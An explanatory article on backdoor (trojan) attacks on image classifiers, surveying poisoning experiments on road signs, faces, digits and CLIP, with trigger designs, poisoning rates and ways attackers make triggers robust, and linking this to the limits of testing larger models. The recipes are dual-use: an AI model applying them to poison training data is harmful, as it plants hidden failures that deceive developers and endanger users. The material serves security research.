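# Trojans in image classifiers and what they show about testing larger models

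## What is a trojan in an image classifier?

A trojan is a rule inside a trained neural network that changes the network's output when a certain pattern appears in the input and otherwise has no effect. Many papers call it a "backdoor", after the hidden code that lets an intruder into a computer system with a password the intruder chose. Researchers began planting trojans in image classifiers in 2017, mainly to find out whether an attacker could do the same. The experiments also matter for other neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, because developers judge these networks largely by running them on test inputs and counting the failures, and ordinary test inputs may never set off a trojan.

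### Classifiers and held-out tests

An image classifier takes in a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list. For example, the system in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) finds US road signs in photographs from a car-mounted camera and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The classifier is a neural network, and it receives each photograph as a long list of numbers recording the colour of each pixel. It passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one probability per label, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest probability.

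A training program sets the network's weights. It runs labelled pictures through the network, uses a "loss function" to measure how far the outputs are from the correct labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average loss, repeating this many thousands of times. The program is given no separate definition of a stop sign. Learning any pattern that accompanies the label "stop" lowers the loss, whether that pattern is the octagon, the red paint or something nobody intended.

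A large network can memorise its training pictures, so a good score on them proves little. Developers therefore keep some labelled pictures out of training and run the finished network on those. This is a held-out test. Its result is an average over the n pictures in the test set:

test error = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the network, xᵢ a picture, yᵢ its correct label, and ℓ equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. What the developer wants to know is a different quantity, the error to expect on a fresh picture X with correct label Y:

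expected error = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out conditions under which the test error is a sound estimate of the expected error. The test pictures must be independent of the network, which rules out training on them. There must also be enough of them, and they must be independent samples from the same distribution that later pictures will come from. Meeting the first condition takes discipline, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) quotes the advice to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

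No such discipline guarantees that the assumption about the distribution holds, and Freiesleben and Zezulka call it "not directly testable". They cite a study of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers rebuilt its test set by following the original recipe for collecting it, and existing classifiers did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures. No attack was involved, and the researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets were assembled. For the road-sign system, the assumption means that a score of 90% covers signs like the ones in the test set. If none of those has a yellow sticker on it, the score doesn't measure how well the system classifies signs with one.

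### Planting a trojan

Majurski, Juba and colleagues (2020), in *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, explain the basic method using road signs. An attacker adds to the training data a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled "speed limit sign". Adding such examples is called poisoning. The yellow square is the trigger, the pattern that activates the trojan. "Speed limit" is the target label, the output the attacker wants when the trigger is present. The network is then trained as usual. To reduce the loss, it has to output "stop" for plain stop signs and "speed limit" for stop signs with a yellow square, and it has ample capacity to learn both.

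NIST (2025), the US standards institute, specifies in its definition of a trojan that the trigger "must be rare in the normal operating environment", because a common one would disrupt the network's normal operation and make users suspicious. For example, a red octagon would not work as a trigger for a road-sign classifier, because stop signs are red octagons.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned. Papers differ slightly in how they count. Gu and colleagues leave the original pictures in place and add poisoned copies, so a rate of 10% in their work means ten extra pictures for every hundred originals. Two further numbers describe the finished network, and Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give the standard formulas. Clean accuracy is the probability of a correct answer on an ordinary test picture:

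clean accuracy = Pr[f(x) = y]

For the attack success rate, write T(x) for the picture x with the trigger added and t for the target label:

attack success rate = Pr[f(T(x)) = t]

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tighten the second formula by counting only pictures whose correct label is not already the target:

attack success rate = Pr[f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t]

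The condition after the bar matters because it excludes pictures that already belong to the target class. If a classifier with ten equally common classes labels every picture correctly and ignores the trigger, the attack's success rate is zero with the condition but 10% without it, because a tenth of the test pictures are in the target class. In the stop-sign case, the attacker cares only about stop signs, so the rate is the share of stickered stop signs that the network labels as speed limits.

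A trojan need not have a single target label. In one of Gu and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, the trigger was meant to turn every digit into the next one up, and in another with road signs, it was meant to produce a random wrong label. Poisoning also doesn't require false labels, although they make it easier. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" looks odd to anyone who checks. Turner and colleagues hid 100 mislabelled pictures among 50,000, ranked the whole set by how badly a separately trained classifier did on each picture, and found about 20 of the 100 by looking through the worst 300. They therefore developed clean-label poisoning, in which every poisoned example keeps its correct label. Stamping the trigger on correctly labelled pictures does not work well on its own, because the network can already classify them by their ordinary features and learns little about the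 trigger. Turner and colleagues first distort the pictures slightly to make the ordinary features harder to use.

### Who is in a position to do it

Training a large network takes more computing power than many users own. Gu and colleagues note that two days before the main machine-learning conference's 2017 deadline, the price of renting one powerful Amazon machine reached its maximum of $144 an hour. Their paper starts from the two usual ways of reducing that cost.

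In one attack setting, the user outsources the training. The user specifies the architecture (the number and size of the layers), sends the training data and gets back a set of weights. Because the user does not entirely trust the trainer, they test the returned network on a validation set that the trainer has never had, and accept it if its accuracy reaches a threshold a*. The threshold might come from a service contract or from the score of a simpler model that the user trained in-house. A dishonest trainer can do nearly anything during training, including adding poisoned examples, altering the settings of the learning algorithm and even writing in weights by hand. But the trainer cannot change the architecture. They cannot add a second network to detect a trigger such as a yellow square, so the trojan has to fit into the same weights that classify ordinary images.

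The other way is to download a finished network and adapt it, which is called transfer learning. In Gu and colleagues' example, a user takes a classifier for US road signs from an online repository and retrains its last layers to recognise Swedish ones. The attacker has less control because the user does the final round of training on clean pictures. For the attack to succeed, the trojan must still work after that retraining, and the adapted network must score well on a Swedish validation set that the attacker may know nothing about.

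Both cases assume an attacker who has had full access to the network. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a much weaker attacker, who does not know the network's architecture, cannot read the training data and can only slip a few examples into it. In the paper's example, a company uses face recognition to unlock its doors, and an employee on the data-collection team wants to pass for someone with more access. The trigger could be a pair of reading glasses. Chen and colleagues limited themselves to between 5 and about 50 poisoned pictures in a training set of roughly 600,000, or at most about one picture in 12,000.

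An attacker may not need an insider. Developers of large systems collect training data from the open web, and *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) notes that an outsider can post corrupted examples online and wait for data-gathering programs to collect them. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) lists other routes, including tampered software libraries and changes to a network's weights after deployment. The outsider with a handful of pictures is the case to keep in mind when considering what tests can reveal, because an honest developer who trains the network in-house can still end up with a trojan.

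### Adversarial examples and older kinds of poisoning

Trojans are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which can also involve stickers on stop signs. An adversarial example is an input altered, often very slightly, so that a network trained without tampering gets it wrong. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. They did not change the training data. They computed the stickers from the network itself, using a program that searched for a small, printable pattern that would push the network's output towards the wrong label across many distances, angles and lighting conditions.

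With an adversarial example, the attacker has to use whatever pattern the network happens to be vulnerable to. With a trojan, the attacker chooses the pattern first, such as a yellow Post-it note, and training makes the network respond to it. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes an adversarial attacker as analysing the model to find a feature that it treats as a sign of some class, and a trojan attacker as introducing the feature during training. Gu and colleagues expected trojans to remain a threat even if someone made networks robust to adversarial examples, because networks are meant to recognise particular properties of an input and treat them specially.

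Trojans are harder to distinguish from adversarial examples by behaviour alone. Some adversarial patterns work on almost any picture, as a trigger does. Gao and colleagues call such a pattern a "ghost" backdoor, present in a network that nobody poisoned, but add that a trigger usually succeeds more often. The two can also differ in who is able to exploit them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) notes that anyone may be able to exploit a natural adversarial example, whereas only someone with a secret key can activate the trojans constructed in that paper. The yellow-sticker trojan has no such protection, so anyone with a Post-it note can set it off, on purpose or by accident.

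Poisoning is older than trojans in image classifiers. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers fed fake suspicious traffic to a system that learned to recognise computer worms. In 2008 another group poisoned the email filter SpamBayes by sending it spam full of words from legitimate email. Once trained on those messages, the filter began to block legitimate email too. These attacks worsen the system's overall performance, and NIST notes that developers can usually detect them by monitoring standard performance metrics. The 2017 experiments instead confined the damage to inputs with a trigger.

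### Conditional, hidden, sharp

A trojan could be described briefly as "a sharp hidden conditional". Each of the three words names a separate property, and a network could have one without another.

"Conditional" means that the output depends on the trigger. A high attack success rate is most of the evidence for this, but it needs a control, because a sticker also covers part of the sign and might confuse any classifier. The control is a clean network, trained without poisoned data and tested on the same stickered pictures. Gu and colleagues made this comparison for the trojan that causes random wrong labels. The yellow square cut the clean network's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, and the poisoned network's from 86.4% to 1.3%. This suggests that the sticker alone accounts for about 8 points of the poisoned network's drop, and the learned rule accounts for the rest.

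"Hidden" means that results on ordinary test inputs stay almost the same. It is a claim about test scores, and a hidden rule in this sense might still be plain to someone who inspected the training data or the weights. The measure, in Abbasi and colleagues' notation, is the change in clean accuracy:

ΔCA = CA(poisoned) − CA(honest)

The figures just quoted give a drop in accuracy of 3.6 percentage points, which Gu and colleagues call marginal. A user who outsources training might not notice it, because they have no honestly trained network to compare with, only the threshold a*. If an honest network would have scored above a*, the trojaned one can score lower and still pass. Small losses are also hard to tell from chance. On a test set of 1,000 pictures, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about one point, so a loss smaller than that would be indistinguishable from sampling error.

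"Sharp" means that the output switches over a small change in the input. Clean accuracy and the attack success rate don't measure sharpness, because they cover only pictures with no trigger and pictures with the full one. To test for it, an experimenter can gradually fade in the yellow square, shrink it or shift its colour, and plot the attack success rate at each step. Turner and colleagues' trigger suits this test because they can set its strength anywhere from 0, which leaves the picture unchanged, to 255, the full black-and-white pattern. A flip in one picture's label isn't evidence of a sharp rule, because a classifier always reports a single label, so any picture that ends up with the target label has to flip at some exact strength even if the underlying probabilities change slowly. If the rule is sharp, the probabilities should jump, and different pictures should flip at nearly the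 same strength.

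## What did the poisoning experiments find?

Most poisoning experiments report the attack success rate and clean accuracy, and attackers did well on both from the start. In 2017, Gu and colleagues trained networks that labelled more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. On ordinary signs, the networks' average accuracy stayed within three points of that of a network trained without poisoned pictures. Later researchers mostly tried to reduce what an attacker needs, and by 2026 one attack worked with 20 faintly altered photographs, all correctly labelled. But some trojans caused large accuracy losses on a single class, and several attacks failed almost completely.

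### Handwritten digits

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. A network they trained without poisoned pictures classified 99.5% of the test digits correctly. For the trigger, they tried a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. That corner is dark in every original picture, so neither trigger could appear by accident.

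In the simpler experiment, the trojan makes the network read one chosen digit as another when the bright pixel is present, such as a 1 as a 5. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ordered pairs of different digits with this single-pixel trigger. On ordinary digits, no poisoned network's error rate was more than 0.17 percentage points above the unpoisoned network's, and some were 0.05 points below it. The test set has about 10,000 digits, so 0.17 points is about 17 pictures. On triggered digits, the networks almost always gave the attacker's label. The least reliable trojan, which turned 1 into 5, failed on 0.09% of triggered pictures.

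The "all-to-all" trojan is more demanding because the network must label every triggered digit as the next one up. It still has to recognise the digit, rather than output one fixed label whenever the bright pixel is there. Gu and colleagues found that a single ordinary network could also learn this rule. Its average error was 0.56% on triggered digits, counted against the shifted labels, and 0.48% on ordinary digits, compared with 0.50% for a network trained only on clean data.

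These attackers had a lot of control. In some cases Gu and colleagues had to adjust the learning algorithm's settings before training would converge. A dishonest trainer could do this, but an outsider who only contributes pictures could not. Gu and colleagues also used many poisoned pictures. They describe the attack as succeeding with "only 10%" of the training data poisoned, and found that higher rates made the trigger more reliable but raised the error on ordinary digits.

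### Road signs

The road-sign system had a harder task than recognising digits on a plain dark background. It was trained on 8,612 pictures and had to find signs in street photographs, at varying distances and angles. Gu and colleagues made three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. They pasted these digitally onto stop signs and labelled the altered pictures as speed limits. The table gives their results in per cent.

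| Test pictures | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs without sticker, correct | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Speed-limit signs without sticker, correct | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Warning signs without sticker, correct | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average without sticker, correct | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Stop signs with sticker, labelled "speed limit" | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

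Average accuracy on clean images fell by 0.7 points in the yellow-square network, rose by 0.2 in the flower network, and fell by 2.9 in the bomb network. The first two results fit the loss of less than 1% reported in the paper's introduction, and the common summary that a trojan leaves clean accuracy unchanged, but the bomb result does not.

The losses are larger in the speed-limit row, where the bomb network classified 76.3% of ordinary signs correctly, 12 points fewer than the honest network and with about twice its error rate. The other two poisoned networks also did worse on speed-limit signs, by 5.4 and 3.6 points, and all three did slightly better on warning signs. The reported averages fit a test set in which speed-limit signs make up a little over a fifth of the pictures and warning signs nearly half. With those proportions, a 12-point loss on speed-limit signs lowers the average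 by less than 3 points.

A user who checked each class separately would be more likely to notice something wrong with the bomb network, provided they knew what score to expect. Even then, a weak score on one class isn't proof of a trojan. Gu and colleagues report only one set of figures for each sticker, and accuracy on a class can vary between training runs for reasons unrelated to a trojan. It is also slightly surprising that the networks missed real speed-limit signs, since one might expect extra pictures labelled "speed limit" to make a network use that label too often.

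To test whether the trojan would work with a real sticker, Gu and colleagues put a standard yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. The stickers in its training images were all digital, scaled to the size of each sign but not tilted to match its angle. A trojan learned from edited pictures can therefore respond to a real object, but a single photograph is little evidence of how often that would happen.

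### After retraining on Swedish signs

The next experiment tested whether the trojan survives transfer learning. Gu and colleagues retrained the last three layers of the US road-sign network from scratch on clean Swedish pictures. The Swedish data has five classes and the US data three, so the old output labels disappear. The attacker can no longer count on a particular wrong label and can only hope the sticker lowers the network's accuracy.

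The sticker still lowered accuracy after retraining, though by less than in the original network. The retrained network classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, while a clean network retrained in the same way scored 72.7%, so a user comparing the two would have preferred the one with the trojan. On stickered signs, the poisoned network's accuracy fell to 61.6% and the clean network's to 70.2%. The sticker therefore lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in the poisoned network and 2.5 in the clean one, which suggests that the trojan accounts for about 11 points of the drop.

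The effect varied by class. On "mandatory" signs, the sticker cut the poisoned network's accuracy from 69.0% to 46.7%, but the clean network's only from 55.3% to 50.5%. On warning signs, the clean network's accuracy also fell sharply, from 68.1% to 50.8%, so most of the poisoned network's 23-point drop there probably came from the sticker rather than the poisoning.

The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, a 25% average drop in accuracy, from a strengthened version of the attack. Gu and colleagues identified neurons in the US network that were active only when the trigger was present, and multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by a factor k before the retraining. They highlight k = 20, which gave 45.1% accuracy on stickered Swedish signs. That is 25 points below the honestly trained network's accuracy on stickered signs, which seems to be the comparison behind the abstract's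 figure.

Strengthening the trojan also made it easier to notice, because the network became less accurate on ordinary signs. At k = 20, accuracy on ordinary Swedish signs was 68.3%. The paper describes the drop as 3%, but 68.3% is 4.4 points below the honest network's accuracy and 6.6 points below the poisoned network's before strengthening. At k = 100, accuracy fell to 30.8% on signs with the sticker, but it also fell to 59.4% on ordinary signs. A stronger trojan therefore does more damage but makes the user more likely to reject the network.

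### A few photographs among 600,000

Chen and colleagues tested the weaker attacker, who can only add pictures to the training data. They used about 600,000 face pictures from YouTube videos of 1,283 people. Their face recognition system accepted a match only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85, as a door lock that recognizes faces might.

In the narrowest version of the attack, the trigger is one particular photograph. The researchers made five copies of a photograph of one person, each with slight random noise, labelled them with a second person's name and put them in the training set. They ran the experiment ten times. Each time, the trained network identified the original photograph and all 20 new noisy copies as the second person. Its accuracy on clean images was between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for a network trained without the poisoned copies.

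The 100% figure covers copies of one photograph that differ by amounts too small for a person to notice, so it isn't evidence that the same person could walk up to a camera on another day and get in. For that, an attacker would want a trigger that works on any photograph and any face, such as a pair of glasses. This kind of trigger took more poisoned pictures. With medium-sized glasses drawn onto the faces, 57 gave a success rate of around 90%, and clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 98.00%.

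Fifty-seven pictures in 600,000 is a poisoning rate of about 0.01%, which understates how concentrated the poisoning was. The data contains about 470 pictures per person on average, so 57 extra pictures would make up roughly a ninth of those with the target's name. The training program also drew the same number of pictures for each person in every pass through the data, so a person's share of the whole collection mattered little. For a trojan with one target label, the poisoned share of that label's pictures may be more informative than the overall rate.

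The attack's success also depended on the design of the glasses. To make the poisoned pictures less conspicuous, Chen and colleagues drew the glasses faintly in the training data and used them at full strength in the test. With 57 poisoned pictures, purple sunglasses still worked more than 90% of the time, but large black-framed reading glasses worked only 7.25% of the time. The researchers suggest that sunglasses are easier to learn because they change a larger area around the eyes. With 577 pictures, every design they tried worked more than 90% of the time.

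Real glasses gave more mixed results. Five friends of the researchers posed for photographs from five angles, once in sunglasses and once in reading glasses. The researchers trained the network on pictures of four of them, along with digitally edited pictures, and tested it on the fifth. With 40 poisoned pictures, the sunglasses worked in every photograph of two of the five people. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200. The reading glasses were less effective, but with 80 poisoned pictures they worked for each person from at least one of the five angles, which might be enough for an intruder who can turn their head and try again.

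Poisoning sometimes lowered accuracy on clean pictures. When the researchers blended a faint cartoon into 1,154 poisoned pictures, clean accuracy fell to 95.59%, about 2.2 points below that of the network trained without poisoning. The attacker didn't need that many poisoned pictures, since half as many gave nearly the same success rate.

### Attacks without the training data or false labels

A company that publishes a trained network often keeps the training data private. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker can download such a network and trojan it without that data, by retraining part of it on artificial inputs computed from the network itself. They trojaned five networks this way. When the trigger was added to the original test data, the face-recognition network gave the attacker's chosen label 95.5% of the time, the speech-recognition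 and age-recognition networks did so 100% of the time, and a network that judges the attitude of sentences did so 90.8% of the time. The fifth network steered a simulated car, and a roadside sign used as the trigger raised its steering error from 0.018 to 0.393.

The work took between two hours and three and a half days per network, on a laptop. The attack lowered accuracy on clean inputs by an average of 2.35 points, and by as much as 3.5 for the sentence network. That is more than in most of the face-recognition experiments, where the clean pictures were still in the training set. The attacker also could not freely choose the trigger. Liu and colleagues could pick its outline, such as a logo's shape, but a program had to compute the colours inside it. When they tried arbitrary logos, the attack hardly worked.

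Turner and colleagues measured how many poisoned pictures an attack needs when every label is correct. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training pictures per class. They repeated the ordinary attack, which uses false labels, and found that 75 poisoned pictures, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough for a high success rate. Then they put the same trigger on correctly labelled pictures. Even with 1,250 of them, a quarter of the target class, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. When they distorted the pictures before adding the trigger, 75 were enough for the success rate to pass 50% for half the classes.

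These trojans had no apparent effect on clean accuracy, with one exception. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger on all 5,000 pictures of the target class, the network came to rely on it entirely and misclassified the whole class whenever the trigger was missing. An ordinary held-out test would catch that, because a tenth of the test pictures belong to the class. To keep a clean-label trojan hidden, the attacker has to leave the trigger off enough pictures for the network to learn the class properly.

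Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, also kept every label correct but did not distort the pictures. They added a faint trigger across the whole image. For handwritten digits, it was a gradual brightening from one side to the other, which is hard to see against a dark background. The attack needed many poisoned pictures. With 40% of the target digit's pictures poisoned, the success rate at the same trigger strength was between 69% and 91%, depending on the digit. With 20% poisoned, it ranged from 23% for the digit 4 to 77% for the digit 2, and it fell quickly at lower percentages. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed above 97%, compared with about 99% for a network trained without poisoned pictures.

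Barni and colleagues had less success with German road signs, where the busy background interferes with the trigger, a faint wave pattern. In many cases they had to make the pattern much stronger at test time than in training. They also averaged the success rates over the seven classes that were easiest to attack, so the averages overstate how well the trigger worked on signs in general.

### Warped pictures and captioned pictures

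Stickers and wave patterns add something to a picture, whereas *WaNet* (2021) bends the picture slightly, as if it were printed on a sheet of rubber. People are bad at noticing such small distortions, but a network can learn to recognise them. The paper reports high accuracy on clean pictures and a high attack success rate. However, the method specifies how the network trains on warped, noisy and ordinary pictures, which an outsider who contributes only a few photographs can't control.

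The largest training sets have captions instead of class labels. CLIP, a widely used system trained on captioned images, has one network for images and one for text, which learn to match each picture with its caption. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the system picks the closest match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the system needs no labelled examples of the classes.

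Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, poisoned CLIP models trained on 3 million and 15 million captioned pictures. None of the models had a statistically significant loss of zero-shot accuracy. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that their attack succeeded with 0.01% of the training samples poisoned, which would be 300 pictures in a collection of 3 million. According to the same paper, attacks on ordinary classifiers generally need to poison 1% to 10% of the samples.

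Attacks on ordinary image classifiers can also work with little poisoned data. Turner and colleagues needed to poison 0.15% of the training pictures when they used false labels, and the glasses in the face-recognition experiments needed about 0.01%. Success rates against CLIP also vary. In *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023), an undefended model gave the target class for 78% of triggered pictures. The CLIP experiments matter mainly because the captioned training pictures come from the open web, where an outsider can plant poisoned ones.

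### Twenty pictures with correct labels

In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) poisoned very few pictures, kept their labels correct and used a faint trigger. The trigger is a fine checkerboard that changes each pixel by at most 10 on a scale of 255. On CIFAR-10 they altered 20 of the 50,000 training pictures, or 0.04%, and the network then gave the target label for 95.72% of triggered test pictures. An unpoisoned network gave that label for 5.20% of the same pictures, so the pattern alone does not explain the result. Accuracy on clean pictures was 94.55%, compared with 94.14% for the unpoisoned network. The success rate varied slightly with the target label and averaged 93.04% over all ten classes. With a single poisoned picture, it was 74.41%.

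For comparison, Yang and colleagues ran older clean-label attacks with the same 20 pictures and the same limit on how much each pixel could change. Turner and colleagues' method succeeded 0.57% of the time and Barni and colleagues' method 0.36%. Both had worked in their original papers with more pictures or larger changes, so the comparison shows how much less poisoning an attack now needs.

Results on other collections varied. On celebrity faces sorted into eight classes, 20 poisoned pictures out of 162,770 gave a success rate of 100%. On 100 classes from ImageNet, which has larger and more detailed photographs, the attack needed a stronger checkerboard and 520 pictures to reach 83.76%. With 460 pictures, the success rate was only 59.23%. Those 520 pictures are only 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class, so an attacker would need a good deal of access to that class's pictures.

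### When the attacks fail

In each of these papers, the researchers tested their own attack under conditions they chose, so it is hard to tell what its success depended on. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) varied the conditions systematically. They trained more than 11,000 poisoned networks, using four architectures and three image datasets. Their triggers were mostly coloured squares, and they varied the square's size, position and colour, as well as the poisoning rate, from 0.5% to 2%. They started with networks already trained on ImageNet and retrained only the later parts.

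The trojans were usually well hidden, because average accuracy on clean images fell by less than one point in almost every setting. The exception was ResNet, a very deep network, on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Its accuracy fell from 83.96% to 81.90% at the highest poisoning rate. The losses grew with the poisoning rate, so an attacker can't keep adding poisoned pictures without making the trojan easier to notice.

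The attack success rate was much less predictable, and no colour or position worked best in every case. On TinyImageNet, squares in the corners mostly had a success rate near zero, while squares in the middle worked well. On the handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, small squares did worse in the middle, where they overlap the object. A black square in the corner of a digit image had little effect because the corner is already black.

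The trigger's size often determined whether the attack worked. In one setting, at a poisoning rate of 1%, enlarging the square from 6% to 8% of the picture's width and height raised the success rate on ResNet from 40% to more than 90%. With the larger squares, raising the poisoning rate often made little difference. Abad and colleagues conclude that size matters more than the poisoning rate, but that may hold only within the range they tested, since other experimenters made tiny triggers work by poisoning far more pictures.

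In an extreme example, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, trained a network to detect 14 diseases in chest X-rays and used a single black pixel as the trigger. They put the trigger on 40% of the training images. At its best point in training, the network reported the target disease in every triggered image that did not show it. Its score on ordinary images fell only from 0.846 to 0.824, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

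In that experiment, however, Nwadike and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the network gave the target disease a probability of at least 0.6, and by that standard even an unpoisoned network scored 57.4%. With a threshold of 0.9, the unpoisoned network scored 26.8% and the poisoned one still scored 100%. These are the best scores from any point in training. At the worst point, the one-pixel and four-pixel triggers were much less reliable than triggers of nine pixels or more.

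Triggers that people can't see did worse than squares when Abad and colleagues tested them under the same conditions. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the warping trigger from *WaNet* reached a success rate of at most 59%, while a coloured square reached 99%. At 0.5%, warping reached at most 12%. That may be little better than no attack, since a model that ignores the trigger would score 10% with ten classes if the count includes images from the target class. An attacker who wants to escape human inspection may therefore have to poison more images or control more of the training.

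Routine training practices can also defeat a trojan by accident. Developers often train on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each picture so that the network does not depend on where things are in the frame. When Turner and colleagues did this, a trigger in one corner became almost useless. They then put the trigger in all four corners, and the attack worked better than it had without the flipping and cropping.

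The network's architecture also matters, although it is less clear why. Abad and colleagues found that VGG, which had the most neurons of their four networks, was usually the easiest to trojan. AlexNet, an older and simpler network, was the hardest. When they retrained only its last layer, the attack's success rate was close to zero. They conclude that networks with more capacity are more vulnerable because they can learn a pattern from a handful of examples. But the networks differ in other ways too, and the experimenters suspect that part of AlexNet's resistance comes from where it uses dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training.

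The checkerboard results point to a different explanation. A network that is better at learning from few examples may also be better at learning the attacker's examples. Yang and colleagues trained six kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with the same 20 poisoned pictures, and the networks that did best on ordinary pictures were also the easiest to trojan. DenseNet-121 had the highest clean accuracy, 95.53%, and the highest attack success rate, 98.83%. ViT-Small, a transformer, had the lowest of both, at 83.81% and 35.77%. Transformers tend to need a lot of data when trained from scratch, and CIFAR-10 is small. On the ImageNet pictures, a different transformer started with weights already trained on ImageNet, and the attack succeeded 79.21% of the time, close to the 82.13% for a ResNet. More accurate networks are not always easier to trojan, though. In experiments by Abad and colleagues, ResNet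 was more accurate than VGG on CIFAR-10 but harder to trojan at low poisoning rates.

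## How sharp is the line between triggered and ordinary images?

Researchers usually measure the attack success rate only with the trigger used in training. To find out how sharply a trojaned network separates triggered images from ordinary ones, they have to vary the trigger while keeping the network fixed. The results depend heavily on what they vary and on which versions of the trigger the network saw in training.

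### Moving and dimming the patch

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. Their trigger was a 3×3 square of black and grey pixels in the bottom right corner, and it worked every time there. When they moved it two or three pixels, less than a tenth of the image's width, the success rate fell below 50%.

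Li and colleagues stamped the trigger on a quarter of the training pictures, after the random cropping that training programs use to vary pictures. The patch therefore covered the same nine pixels every time, and nothing in training taught the network to respond to it anywhere else.

The grey pixels in the training patch had a value of 128 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Making them darker at test time sharply reduced the success rate, but making them lighter, even fully white, made no difference. The network seems to have learned to respond to a patch at least about as bright as the one it was trained on.

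Because the trigger is sensitive to position, a user who knows nothing about it can disrupt it by altering every picture before classifying it. Li and colleagues tried this with a black and white version of the square. Mirroring the pictures cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to about 1%. So did shrinking them by four pixels and placing them at random inside a black border, although this also lowered clean accuracy, from 91.9% to 87.6% in one network and from 94.1% to 91.4% in the other. Shrinking by only two pixels left success rates of 22.7% and 14.9%. Mirroring did not work against Turner and colleagues' trigger, because it is symmetrical.

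An attacker can remove most of this sensitivity by varying the trigger in training. When Li and colleagues randomly mirrored and shrank the poisoned pictures during training, the square worked 100% of the time, whether or not the user altered the test pictures. The same training lowered the success rate of Turner and colleagues' trigger on unaltered pictures, from 95.6% to 86.0% in one network. Li and colleagues point out that this attack used fewer poisoned pictures, so the network had fewer examples of each variation to learn from.

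The same change helped with real photographs. Li and colleagues printed some triggered pictures and photographed them from near and far. The network trained on a varied trigger gave the target label for every photograph they show, while the network trained on a fixed trigger gave it for none. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), a shorter account of the work, concludes that fixed-trigger attacks are far less effective in the physical world, though a few photographs are weak evidence for how much less. Gu and colleagues' stop-sign trojan may have responded to a real Post-it note because the stickers in its training pictures varied in position and size with the signs.

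Some fixed patches are less sensitive to position. Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, also moved a trigger around CIFAR-10 pictures and found that it worked across a "relatively broad region" around the trained spot. The two teams may have varied their training pictures differently, which could explain the difference in results. In either case, the training data largely determines how much movement a trojan tolerates.

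### Turning up the strength

Chen and colleagues varied the strength of a trigger that covers the whole picture. They blended a fixed pattern into each face using a blend ratio α between 0 and 1:

blended picture = α · pattern + (1 − α) · face

At α = 0 the face is unchanged, and at α = 1 only the pattern remains. One set of experiments used an image of random coloured dots as the pattern, blended into the poisoned training pictures at a ratio of 0.2. Each network was then tested at three ratios. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

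| Poisoned pictures | Tested at 0.1 | Tested at 0.2 | Tested at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1.83 | 53.74 | 97.43 |
| 230 | 5.06 | 74.70 | 99.92 |
| 577 | 6.80 | 75.02 | 99.97 |
| 1,154 | 14.17 | 93.15 | 100 |

With 115 poisoned pictures, the pattern worked only about half the time at the strength used in training. It hardly ever worked at half that strength and nearly always worked at two and a half times it. With more poisoned pictures, the network responded to fainter versions of the pattern.

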